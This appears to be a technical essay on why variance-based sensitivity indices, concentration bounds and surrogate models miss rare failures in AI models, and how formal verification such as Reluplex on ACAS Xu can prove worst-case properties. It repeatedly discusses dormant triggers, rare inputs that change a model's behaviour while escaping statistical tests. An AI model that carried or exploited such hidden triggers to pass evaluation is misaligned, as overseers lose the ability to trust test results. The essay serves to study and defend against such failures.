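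In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replace the output of a component inside GPT-2 small, an early language model, as the model completes a factual sentence. The replacement is the output the same component produced for a different sentence. They divide half the mean squared change in the model's preference for the right answer by the ordinary variance of that preference, which gives an index of the same form as Jansen's. They then repeat the measurement with the component's output set to zero.

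Swapping and deleting can give very different results. For one early component, swapping had 2.3 times the effect of deleting. When it received content from a sentence about the Cologne Carnival, the correct completion "Yahoo" fell from first place to 95th. Standard importance scores ranked this component between ninth and thirteenth of 24, but the swap-based measure ranked it first. Guo and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic for what components do, and it seems useful for that. They ran it on 500 matched pairs of prompts per task, so it has little bearing on failures that occur once in a million prompts.

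Another way to divide up a language model's output is to mask words and assign an effect to every set of words that appears together. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the words "green" and "hand" together push the output towards the meaning "beginner". The effects add up exactly to the model's score on every masked version of the sentence, and only a small subset of them matters much. The sums are exact only for the 2ⁿ masked versions of one n-word sentence, a tiny part of what a user might type.

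### Why a small variance allows a rare failure

Suppose a model's output has a variance of 1 when a dormant trigger is absent. A dormant trigger is a feature that is absent or almost absent from the test data and changes the model's behaviour when present. This one appears with probability one in a billion, independently of the other inputs, and adds 10 to the output. It contributes a variance of 10² × 10⁻⁹ × (1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10⁻⁷, so its total index is also about 10⁻⁷. The trigger would have to add about 3,200 to the output for its index to reach 1%.

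A sample of a million random runs would miss this trigger 999 times out of 1,000. Jansen's estimator would then return exactly zero, because redrawing the trigger would not have changed the output in any pair of runs. A confidence interval computed by resampling those runs would have zero width.

The first-order index is even less useful when the trigger is a combination of features. Suppose the trigger has nine features, each present in a tenth of inputs, and adds 10 to the output only when all nine appear together. Its probability is still one in a billion. Each feature has a total index of about 9 × 10⁻⁸ but a first-order index of only about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, because knowing that one feature is present barely changes the expected output. The whole trigger changes the model's mean dimension by less than one part in a million.

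Analysts still have a reason to use first-order indices for large models, because total indices need far more samples. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, estimate only first-order indices for this reason when they extend the method to neural networks with more than 10,000 inputs. Even so, sampling noise made the estimated indices add up to far more than 1 in a test function with 1,000 inputs, most of them unimportant. They therefore filter out any index that they cannot distinguish from zero. This is sensible for finding the few inputs that matter most, but a rare trigger would be among the first inputs filtered out.

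If the variance does not reveal the trigger, it might still limit how often the output can go wrong. The best such limit from the mean and the variance alone is Cantelli's inequality. For an output Y with mean μ and standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance), it is:

P(Y ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

To guarantee a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶, the failure threshold must be about 1,000 standard deviations above the mean. The table compares this with the margin the engineers would need if they knew the output was normally distributed.

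| Failure probability to guarantee | Margin from mean and variance alone | Margin for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.9 standard deviations | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 | 3.1 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 4.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 31,600 | 6.0 |

If the cart's error has a standard deviation of 4 centimetres, the million-to-one guarantee applies only to errors at least 40 metres above the mean error. The warehouse is 40 metres long, so the bound is vacuous.

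No argument that uses only the mean and variance can give a tighter bound. Suppose an output is 1,000 standard deviations above its mean with probability 1/1,000,001, and a thousandth of a standard deviation below it the rest of the time. This output has exactly the stated mean and variance, and it reaches the bound exactly. Sobol indices do not tighten the bound either, because they only divide the same variance among the inputs, and a single input could be responsible for all of it.

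Cantelli's inequality also requires the true variance. If the one-in-a-billion trigger added a million to the output, the true variance would be about 1,001, but a million runs would probably still give an estimate of about 1.

An index that is known exactly, rather than estimated, does limit the probability of rare, large changes in the output. The average squared change from redrawing input i is 2 × Tᵢ × Var(f), so the chance that a redraw moves the output by at least c is at most 2 × Tᵢ × Var(f) / c². For the trigger, this bound is two in a billion for a change of 10, which is almost exactly the true probability. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) describes a similar guarantee, that the total index is the relative mean-square error of the best approximation that ignores the input. But it is hard to establish that an index is as small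 as 10⁻⁷ when sampling cannot distinguish that value from zero or from 10⁻⁵. Methods that aim to produce a certificate often use the largest change that one input can cause instead of the average squared change.

### Indices for the failure itself

One repair is to replace the output with an indicator that is 1 when the model fails and 0 otherwise, and then analyse which inputs influence whether a failure occurs. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, call this target sensitivity analysis and trace the idea to environmental research in 1980. Conditional sensitivity analysis is limited to what happens within the failure region, such as which inputs make a failure worse.

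If the failure probability is p, the indicator has variance p(1 − p), and the first-order target index of input i is:

Var(P(failure | xᵢ)) / (p(1 − p))

In the trigger example, suppose the model fails exactly when the trigger is present. The trigger then explains all the variance of the indicator. The trigger's index rises from 10⁻⁷ to 1 because the analyst no longer compares a rare event with the model's ordinary variation.

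But if none of the runs contains a failure, the indicator is 0 every time, its estimated variance is 0, and the index is 0 divided by 0. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² random runs, which for the trigger is about a hundred billion.

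Analysts therefore collect failures first. Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023) explain in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* how to use a single set of failures for every input. By Bayes' rule, the chance of failure given xᵢ is p times how common that value is among failures, divided by how common it is overall. If dark clothes are as common in failures as in other encounters, they have no first-order influence. If they appear in almost every failure but few other encounters, their influence is large. The calculation requires no further model runs.

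Engineers often collect failures with methods that approach them in stages. Subset simulation, for example, keeps the runs whose outputs are closest to failure, samples new inputs near them, and repeats. This works for a beam that bends gradually before it breaks. It should work much less well for a trigger that leaves the output unchanged until it is complete, because no run is closer to failure than any other. A developer also can't simply use failures that hired attackers have found, because the calculation assumes that the sample is representative of the failures that occur in use, and attackers look for whatever is easiest to find.

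Having many inputs is a further obstacle. For the trigger made of nine features, each feature has a total target index of 0.9 but a first-order target index of only 9 × 10⁻⁹, so the analyst needs the total index. Computing it with the failure-sample method requires estimating a probability density over all the other inputs at once, which Ehre and colleagues say limits the method to problems with few inputs. Monteiro and colleagues describe earlier estimates of a related measure, the Shapley effect, as typically limited to fewer than ten inputs, whereas an image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. They offer their own method for problems with more inputs.

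Even where target analysis works, it identifies the causes only of failures that someone has already produced. It does not put an upper limit on p, and if the search has found only one of two ways to fail, the indices describe only that one.

### When the inputs depend on each other

The decomposition assumes independent inputs, but neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and words follow grammar. When inputs are dependent, the terms of the decomposition are no longer unique, and their variances no longer add up to the total because covariances between terms also contribute. One remedy is to transform the inputs in sequence into independent ones. The resulting indices then depend on the order, and Ehre and colleagues note that d inputs have d! possible orders, which is more than 3.6 million for ten inputs.

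An extreme case shows how much is at stake. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value and the model's output is simply the value of the first. The measures on offer give four different accounts of the same model:

| Measure | First pixel (used) | Second pixel (ignored) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 1 |
| Total index, redrawing each pixel to match the other | 0 | 0 |
| Half the mean squared change, redrawing each pixel independently, as a share of the variance | 1 | 0 |
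| Shapley effect | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second pixel has a first-order index of 1 because it predicts the output perfectly. The total index is zero for both pixels because knowing either one determines the other. An input's Shapley effect is the additional share of the variance it explains, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1, but Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that they can be positive for an input that does not affect the output, as they are for the second pixel here.

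Only the third measure identifies which pixel the model uses. Hahn and colleagues applied it to photographs to produce maps of pixel importance. However, this measure tests the model on images in which the two pixels differ, and such images never occur in use. Their mean dimensions avoid this problem only in part, because they calculated them from combinations of pixels that are uncorrelated in the data but not necessarily independent.

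Correlation between inputs can also shrink an index while the model stays the same. Hart and Gremaud use the function 1.5x₁ + 1.25x₂ + x₃ with normally distributed inputs. If the inputs are independent, x₁ has a total index of 0.47. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the index falls to about 0.025, because the other two inputs now predict most of what x₁ would contribute. The ranking of the three inputs does not change. The small index does not show that the model barely responds to x₁, since its coefficient is still 1.5.

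### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Every index also depends on how often the analyst assumes each input value occurs. In Hoyt and Owen's experiment, the mean dimension of the probability assigned to the digit 0 was 3.5 when they drew the pixels from images of zeros and 36 when they drew them from images of ones. The mean dimension of the raw score varied much less, at 1.9 and 1.5.

The rare trigger's index is far more sensitive than this. If a user publishes the trigger and it then appears in a tenth of all inputs, the variance it contributes rises from 10⁻⁷ to 9, and its index from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.9. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, raise the same problem, because an attacker does not draw inputs from the analyst's distribution.

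Hart and Gremaud offer a partial check on how much the indices depend on the assumed input distribution. It needs no new model runs and very little extra computation. They calculate which small change to the distribution would alter the indices most, then reweight the existing runs to match the altered distribution. They tried this on a simple model of atmospheric convection with six uncertain inputs. Two inputs were clearly the most influential, but the size and order of their indices were uncertain. A third had little influence under every change they tried. A single list of indices would not have shown which of these findings depended on the assumed distribution.

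But the method can at most double the assumed density at any point, before rescaling. The night shift in the warehouse multiplied the probability of the bad brightness band by a thousand. And if none of the original runs fell in that band, reweighting them could not reveal the 5-metre error.

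## Can a sensitivity measure or a surrogate model be turned into a certificate?

Sobol indices are a poor guide to rare failures because they average over all the changes an input can cause. An engineer who wants to bound the failure probability can use the largest change instead. Another option is to build a simpler surrogate model, certify it, and bound the difference between its output and the original's. Both methods are mathematically sound, but they require the engineer to know something about the opaque model's worst-case behaviour.

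### From the average change to the largest

Let F be a model with n inputs. For each input j, let Dⱼ be the largest change in the output that altering input j alone can cause, whatever the values of the other inputs:

Dⱼ = sup |F(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, xⱼ′, …, xₙ)|

The McDiarmid diameter D combines these changes through D² = D₁² + … + Dₙ². In 1989 the mathematician Colin McDiarmid proved that, if the inputs are independent, the output falls short of its mean by M or more with a probability of at most:

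exp(−2M² / D²)

The same limit applies to outputs that exceed the mean by M or more. If the system fails when its output crosses a threshold at distance M from the mean, the formula bounds the failure probability.

Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz (2008) based a certification method on this inequality in *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities*. They treat M as the margin and D as the uncertainty U, which gives the ratio M/U used for nuclear weapons an exact meaning. A ratio of 1.52 guarantees a failure probability of at most one in 100, and a ratio of 2.63 guarantees at most one in a million. The 2.63 cannot be compared directly with the 1,000 standard deviations that Cantelli's inequality required, because D is at least twice the standard deviation and can be far larger.

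The method has four requirements:

- The inputs are independent of each other.
- The analyst knows the range of each input, though not how likely the values within it are.
- The analyst knows the mean output or can estimate it from runs.
- The analyst knows each Dⱼ, or at least a value that it cannot exceed.

The analyst does not need a formula for F. The work of finding D also does not grow as failures become rarer, which Lucas and colleagues consider a major advantage over random sampling.

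In the earlier warehouse cart example, the distance error was 0 with a clean lens, 2 centimetres with a dirty lens and light clothes, and 6 centimetres with a dirty lens and dark clothes. Changing the lens can change the error by up to 6, and changing the clothes by up to 4, so D² = 36 + 16 = 52. The mean error is 2. If an error of 6 counts as a failure, then M = 6 − 2 = 4 and the bound is exp(−32/52), or about 0.54. The true failure probability is 0.25, so the bound is correct but loose.

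The largest change also reveals dormant triggers that a Sobol index can miss. The one-in-a-billion trigger described earlier had an index of about 10⁻⁷, but its Dⱼ is 10 however rarely it appears. However, the inequality doesn't take the trigger's rarity into account, so the bound is no tighter than it would be if the trigger appeared in half of all inputs.

### An example with 784 pixels

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits gives the correct digit a mean score of 0.9, and the engineers count a score of 0.5 or less as a failure, so the margin is M = 0.4. Assume that the 784 pixels are independent and that each has the same Dⱼ.

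| Largest change from one pixel | D² | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31.36 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.3136 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.0784 | 0.017 |
| 0.005 | 0.0196 | 0.00000008 |

The bound is practically vacuous when the largest change is 0.2, and about 8 in 100 million when it is 0.005. Halving the change from 0.01 to 0.005 makes the bound about 200,000 times smaller, because D² is in the exponent. The classifier, its average score and the margin could be identical in every row, so the certificate varies between rows only because the diameters do.

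A single exceptional pixel can make the bound useless. If 783 pixels can each change the score by at most 0.005, but one other pixel can change it by 1 in some image, D² rises to about 1.02 and the bound rises to 0.73.

Estimating the mean is much less of a problem. For an estimate from m runs, Lucas and colleagues subtract D × √(ln(1/ε′)/m) from the margin, where ε′ is the accepted chance of a misleading estimate. In the last row of the table, with 10,000 runs and a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading estimate, this reduces the margin by only 0.005 and raises the bound from 8 to about 12 in 100 million.

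### Finding the diameters is a worst-case search

Calculating Dⱼ means finding the image in which pixel j affects the output most. Lucas and colleagues search for it with optimisation algorithms, including genetic algorithms, which keep and recombine the best candidates. They warn that measuring the slope of the output around typical inputs is not enough, because the largest change could occur far from those inputs.

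A search can also err on the unsafe side by underestimating Dⱼ. The largest change it finds is a lower limit on Dⱼ, but the certificate needs an upper limit. If the search misses the image in which one pixel moves the score by 1, the engineers will put 0.005 into the formula and get a bound of 8 in 100 million, when the correct bound is 0.73.

An exhaustive search is possible only with few inputs. Wallstrom (2013), in *On the application of McDiarmid's inequality to complex systems*, points out that ten inputs with two values each require 1,024 runs. Thirty such inputs would require about a billion.

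Triggers that need a combination of features are especially hard to handle. The earlier nine-feature trigger adds 10 to the output only when all nine features are present. Each feature has a Dⱼ of 10, but the search can discover this only after it has assembled the other eight. If the search fails, the nine features contribute nothing to D². If it succeeds, they contribute 9 × 10² = 900, although the trigger can never change the output by more than 10.

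For some networks, formal verification can derive an upper limit on Dⱼ from the weights. That limit would make the McDiarmid bound sound, but obtaining it requires a worst-case proof first.

### When the bound is worse than an obvious one

Wallstrom compares the McDiarmid bound with a much simpler alternative, building the system to tolerate the whole range of possible outputs. In the cart example, the error never exceeds 6 centimetres, so an error of 7 centimetres has probability zero. McDiarmid's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.38 for the same event.

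Which bound is better depends largely on the effective number of inputs:

n_eff = (D₁ + … + Dₙ)² / (D₁² + … + Dₙ²)

This equals n if all inputs have the same largest change, and is close to 1 if one input dominates. For the cart it is 100/52, or about 1.9. If the mean lies midway between the lowest and highest outputs, the McDiarmid bound can beat the simple one only when n_eff exceeds 2 ln(1/ε), where ε is the target failure probability. For a target of 0.005, this threshold is 10.6. In the computational examples Wallstrom had considered, n_eff was often only three or four. A system whose margin is a tenth of its output range needs an n_eff above 265 for the same target.

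This objection is strong for engineering codes with a few important inputs. It is weaker for images, where n_eff could be in the hundreds if no small group of pixels dominates. The assumption of independence is a bigger problem there.

An extreme case shows how badly the bound can fail without it. Suppose a model averages 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. No pixel can change the average by more than 1/784, so D² = 1/784. The mean output is 0.5 and the system fails at 0.1 or below, so the margin is again 0.4. The formula gives a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. But if every image is a uniform grey, with all shades equally likely, the system fails on one image in ten.

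Real photographs fall between this case and independent pixels. Lucas and colleagues list versions of the inequality for dependent inputs, but the bound weakens as the dependence gets stronger. To use one, an analyst would have to bound how much each pixel can affect the distribution of the others, which is a difficult worst-case problem about the images themselves.

### The best bound that the information allows

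The assumptions behind McDiarmid's inequality allow a tighter bound. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) derives the tightest one by considering every combination of a function and an input distribution that fits the known facts, and taking the highest failure probability among them. If that probability is acceptable, the system is certified. If even the lowest failure probability is unacceptable, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the engineers need more information to decide.

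For two inputs there is an explicit formula. When M lies between the difference and the sum of the two largest changes, the best possible bound is:

(D₁ + D₂ − M)² / (4D₁D₂)

For the cart, this gives (6 + 4 − 4)² / (4 × 6 × 4) = 0.375, compared with 0.54 from McDiarmid's inequality and a true value of 0.25. No calculation that uses only the mean and the two largest changes can give a bound below 0.375, because some other system with the same mean and largest changes fails that often.

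Owhadi and colleagues also applied the method to a steel ball, 1.8 millimetres wide, fired at a steel plate. The inputs were the plate's thickness, the angle of impact and the ball's speed. They counted a shot as a failure if it did not pierce the plate. They assumed that the inputs were independent and had known ranges, and that the mean hole area was between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres.

| Additional knowledge | Method | Upper bound on the failure probability |
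|---|---|---|
| Largest change from each input | McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| Largest change from each input | Best possible bound | 43.7% |
| Exact formula for the hole area | Best possible bound, found numerically | 37.9% |
| Exact formula, and all input values equally likely | Direct calculation | 3.8% |

Better mathematics lowered the bound by about a third, and knowing the formula then lowered it only slightly. Most of the remaining gap came from not knowing the input distribution. This is discouraging for AI models, because engineers with access to the weights have an exact formula for a network but seldom know the distribution of its inputs. This is only one example, though, and the formula might have helped more with other ranges.

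Optimal Uncertainty Quantification can also show where more information would be useful. Narrowing the uncertainty about the angle of impact does not lower the 43.7%, because the worst case does not depend on it. When the formula is known, the worst case combines the thinnest and thickest plates, so Owhadi and colleagues suggest reducing the uncertainty about thickness.

The 43.7% follows from a theorem, but a genetic algorithm found the 37.9%, and an algorithm that stops too early would report a figure that is too low. The search is manageable because the worst case needs at most two values of each input. Three inputs therefore give at most eight combinations to evaluate for each candidate distribution, but 784 pixels give up to 2⁷⁸⁴, which makes an exact calculation of this kind impossible unless the network has some special structure.

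### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simpler or faster model that an analyst fits to imitate another and analyses in its place. Engineers use surrogates because one run of a detailed simulation can take hours. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these surrogates from the simplified models that AI researchers build to make a network easier to understand. To build such a simplified model, researchers may train a small decision tree on the network's answers, which they call distillation.

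A Gaussian process is a surrogate that assumes nearby inputs tend to give similar outputs. It supplies a prediction and a standard deviation, which is small near the training points and grows further away. The standard deviation helps choose where to run the simulation next. But it is reliable only if the smoothness assumption holds, and a dormant trigger breaks that assumption because it changes the output suddenly.

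Polynomial chaos writes the output as a weighted sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the input distribution. The variance is then the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the constant, and the Sobol indices follow directly. In the cart example, let L be +1 for a dirty lens and −1 for a clean one, and let C be +1 for dark clothes and −1 for light ones. The error is exactly:

2 + 2L + C + LC

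The squared weights are 4 for the lens, 1 for the clothes and 1 for their interaction. These are the same variances as before, and the analyst can calculate them from the weights without further runs. But the number of terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. A general polynomial of degree three has 20 terms for three inputs and about 81 million for 784.

Neural networks can also serve as surrogates, and they handle many inputs better. But such a network is itself opaque. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) find that good modelling practice has lagged behind the use of scientific machine learning.

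### Transferring a certificate from the surrogate

Let f be the opaque model and g its surrogate. If the two never differ by more than e on any input in the operational domain, then any limit on g's output also holds for f once the engineer loosens it by e. If they occasionally differ by more, there is still a usable inequality. For a failure threshold t and any allowance h:

P(f ≥ t) ≤ P(g ≥ t − h) + P(f − g ≥ h)

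This holds because f can reach t only if g reaches t − h or the gap between f and g reaches h. The engineer can study the first term using the surrogate alone, but the second term still involves the opaque model.

Developers usually report a surrogate's average error on test data, which does not limit its largest error. The cart in the earlier example has an error of 4 centimetres at almost every brightness but 5 metres within a band one ten-thousandth wide. A surrogate that predicts 4 centimetres everywhere is off by an average of 0.0001 × 4.96 metres, or about half a millimetre, but within the band it is off by 4.96 metres.

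If the engineers knew the average gap exactly, they could bound how often large gaps occur. By Markov's inequality, a gap of 0.96 metres or more has a probability of at most 0.0005/0.96, or about one in 2,000, which would meet the earlier limit of one failure in a thousand. In practice they estimate the average from a sample, and about nine out of ten samples of 1,000 images would miss the band and give a measured gap of zero.

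Palar and colleagues stress that explaining a surrogate is a different task from validating it, and that surrogates can lose accuracy outside their training data. Even a decision tree that is easy to read may differ from the network at a safety-critical input.

### Adding a diameter for the error

The McDiarmid method deals with the gap by giving it a diameter of its own. As McKerns, Strand and colleagues (2012) explain in *Building a Framework for Predictive Science*, the diameter of the real system cannot exceed the sum of two others:

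D(f) ≤ D(g) + D(f − g)

The second term measures the largest change in the *error* that each input can cause. In the 784-pixel example, suppose the surrogate has a largest change of 0.005 per pixel, so that D(g) = 0.14. If D(f − g) is also 0.14, the total is 0.28 and the bound rises from 8 in 100 million to 1.7%. To keep most of the guarantee, the error must therefore change much less than the surrogate does when one input changes. A constant error adds nothing to the diameter, but the engineer must still correct the mean.

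Lucas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ring that crumples as it implodes. A detailed model with 768 beads stood in for reality, and a coarse model with 256 beads was the surrogate. The output was the bending energy at maximum compression. The diameter of the error was far larger than the diameter of the coarse model, because the detailed ring formed fine wrinkles that the coarse one could not represent. Lucas and colleagues had deliberately made the coarse model crude, and they still judged the required margins attainable in practical designs. But a certificate based on the coarse model's diameter alone would have been far too optimistic.

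The method is most useful when tests of the real system are expensive. Scovel and Steinwart (2018), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, show that a small error diameter reduces the number of real tests needed. In one version of their result, one real test per hundred model runs is enough if the error diameter is a hundredth of the model diameter. They note that the diameters may be unknown in practice and develop tests that estimate them from samples under other assumptions.

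For an AI model the saving is less valuable, because developers can usually run the network itself with little compute. The search for D(f − g) also has to query the network. If the network contains a dormant trigger that the surrogate lacks, the trigger's full effect remains in f − g. A surrogate with a simple formula makes D(g) easy to calculate, but most of the difficulty then moves to the error term.

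### A surrogate that works, and why it doesn't scale

Surrogates can imitate small, smooth functions very well. Hahn and colleagues trained a network on the Ishigami function, a standard test case for sensitivity analysis with three independent inputs between −π and π:

sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

They generated 60,000 examples and trained the network on 48,000 of them. Over 20 repetitions, the network's mean dimension averaged 1.241, compared with a true value of 1.24. Estimates were close with only about 200 examples, and adding seven irrelevant inputs made little difference. They also trained a network on 50,000 runs of a nuclear-waste code with 12 uncertain inputs, and it reproduced the sensitivity results that earlier studies had obtained from the code itself.

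This is good evidence that the network learned how the inputs interact on average. But it does not bound the largest gap between the network and the function, because two functions can have the same mean dimension and still differ greatly at some point.

With three inputs, an engineer could close that gap by brute force. A grid with 100 values per input has a million points. The Ishigami function's known slopes imply that its value anywhere is within about 0.95 of its value at the nearest grid point, on a total range of about 28. If the network's slopes had the same limits, checking every grid point would determine the largest gap to within about 1.9, and a finer grid would do better. McDiarmid's inequality doesn't help here because, even with the exact formula, it shows only that the probability of an output at least as high as the function's maximum is at most 51%.

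None of this carries over to images. A grid with only two values for each of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ points. Palar and colleagues note that training points become increasingly sparse as the number of inputs grows, so a surrogate's predictions are guesses over almost the whole space. Neighbouring pixels are also dependent, whereas the Ishigami inputs are independent. The slopes of a trained classifier are not known in advance, unlike those of a three-term formula.

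Text is worse still, because words have no numerical range along which the output could change smoothly. Inserting "not" can reverse the correct answer to a question, so a useful language model has to respond strongly to some single-word changes. Suppose a model's score lies between 0 and 1, and each word of a 100-word prompt can, in some context, move it across that range. Then D² = 100. Even if the words were independent, a margin of 0.4 would give a bound of 0.997.

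## Can worst-case behaviour be proved without an explanation?

Formal verification can prove upper limits that a search cannot. A verifier is a program that uses a network's weights to prove that the network satisfies a stated property on every input in a set. It treats the weights as numbers in a very long formula and does not require an explanation of what any part of the network represents. In the one-input version of the warehouse cart, a verifier could not miss the bad band of brightness, however narrow.

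### From intervals to proofs

A typical network consists mostly of weighted sums, which are easy to bound. The non-linear steps between them make the network hard to bound. The most common of these steps is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron, one layer at a time. Take a tiny network with two inputs between −1 and 1:

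f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

Its two neurons are identical, so the output is always 0. The interval calculation goes as follows:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2].
2. After the ReLU, each neuron lies in [0, 2].
3. The difference lies between 0 − 2 and 2 − 0, so the output interval is [−2, 2].

The bound is correct but much too wide, because the method doesn't track that the two neurons rise and fall together. It therefore allows for one being 2 while the other is 0. In a deep network, this imprecision can accumulate from layer to layer until the bound is too wide to be useful.

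Linear relaxation keeps part of the lost information. Let z be the sum x₁ + x₂, with lower limit l = −2 and upper limit u = 2. The verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1, and the upper line here is z/2 + 1. To find the highest possible output, the verifier uses the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second, which gives z/2 + 1 − αz. With α = ½, the z cancels and the upper limit is 1. The lower limit is −1 by the same reasoning, so the interval shrinks to [−1, 1]. With α at 0 or 1, the upper limit would still be 2, which is why modern verifiers optimise the slopes.

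Branch-and-bound removes the rest of the error by splitting the problem into cases. Both neurons output z if z is at least 0, and both output 0 if z is at most 0. The difference is 0 either way, so the output is always 0. If the bounds in a case are still too wide, the verifier splits that case again. A network with n undecided ReLUs can need up to 2ⁿ cases, although many branches end early because their bounds are tight enough.

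The verifier reached the right answer without a mechanistic explanation. Anyone who had noticed that the two neurons were identical could have skipped these steps, and some researchers hope to use explanations like that to shorten proofs.

### The aircraft that should not collide

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and storing a table that large on certified aircraft hardware was a concern. Developers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

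Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is used. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that simulations cannot rule out a fault between the tested points.

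Their program, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample. It combines the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the desired property, then checks whether any set of values satisfies them all. If none does, the property is true. For the linear parts, it uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five corrections have failed to settle it. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds were often enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

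| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Each proved for 42 networks |
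| 5. If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advisory is consistent within a particular region | Each proved for the 1 network tested |
| 7. If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested |
| 8. If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested |

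The proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours of computing in total. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

These results are much stronger than a test could give, because properties 3 and 4 hold for every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated regions, including any combination that acts as a dormant trigger. But Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee a correct result. They also left for future work the question of whether following the advisories prevents collisions.

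### Why verification is hard even with an explanation

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that verified every such network quickly could therefore be used to solve a huge class of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU can then check a clause:

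y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 otherwise. Adding up the results for n clauses gives n only if every clause is satisfied. To prove that the network's output never reaches n is therefore to prove that the puzzle has no solution. (A further step in the proof deals with inputs between 0 and 1.)

Anyone can state what each neuron in this network does and predict the output for any input, yet proving a simple property of the network can still be extremely hard. A mechanistic explanation is therefore not sufficient for a quick proof, and the ACAS Xu results show that it is not necessary either.

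The theorem concerns the worst case, and practical networks are often easier to verify. Still, the theorem makes it unlikely that faster computers alone will be enough to verify arbitrary large networks.

### The state of the art in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run each tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance, which consists of one network and one property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 instances in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 and settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.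 The benchmarks changed between the two years, so the totals do not measure progress directly.

The ACAS Xu benchmark is now easy for verification tools. Three tools settled all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Some of the original runs had taken days. Much of this success depended on branching, since a deliberately simple tool that used linear relaxation without branching found only 54 of the 139 proofs. Because the exact answers are available, researchers can also use these networks to check statistical estimates of failure rates.

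The table shows the winner's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
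| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

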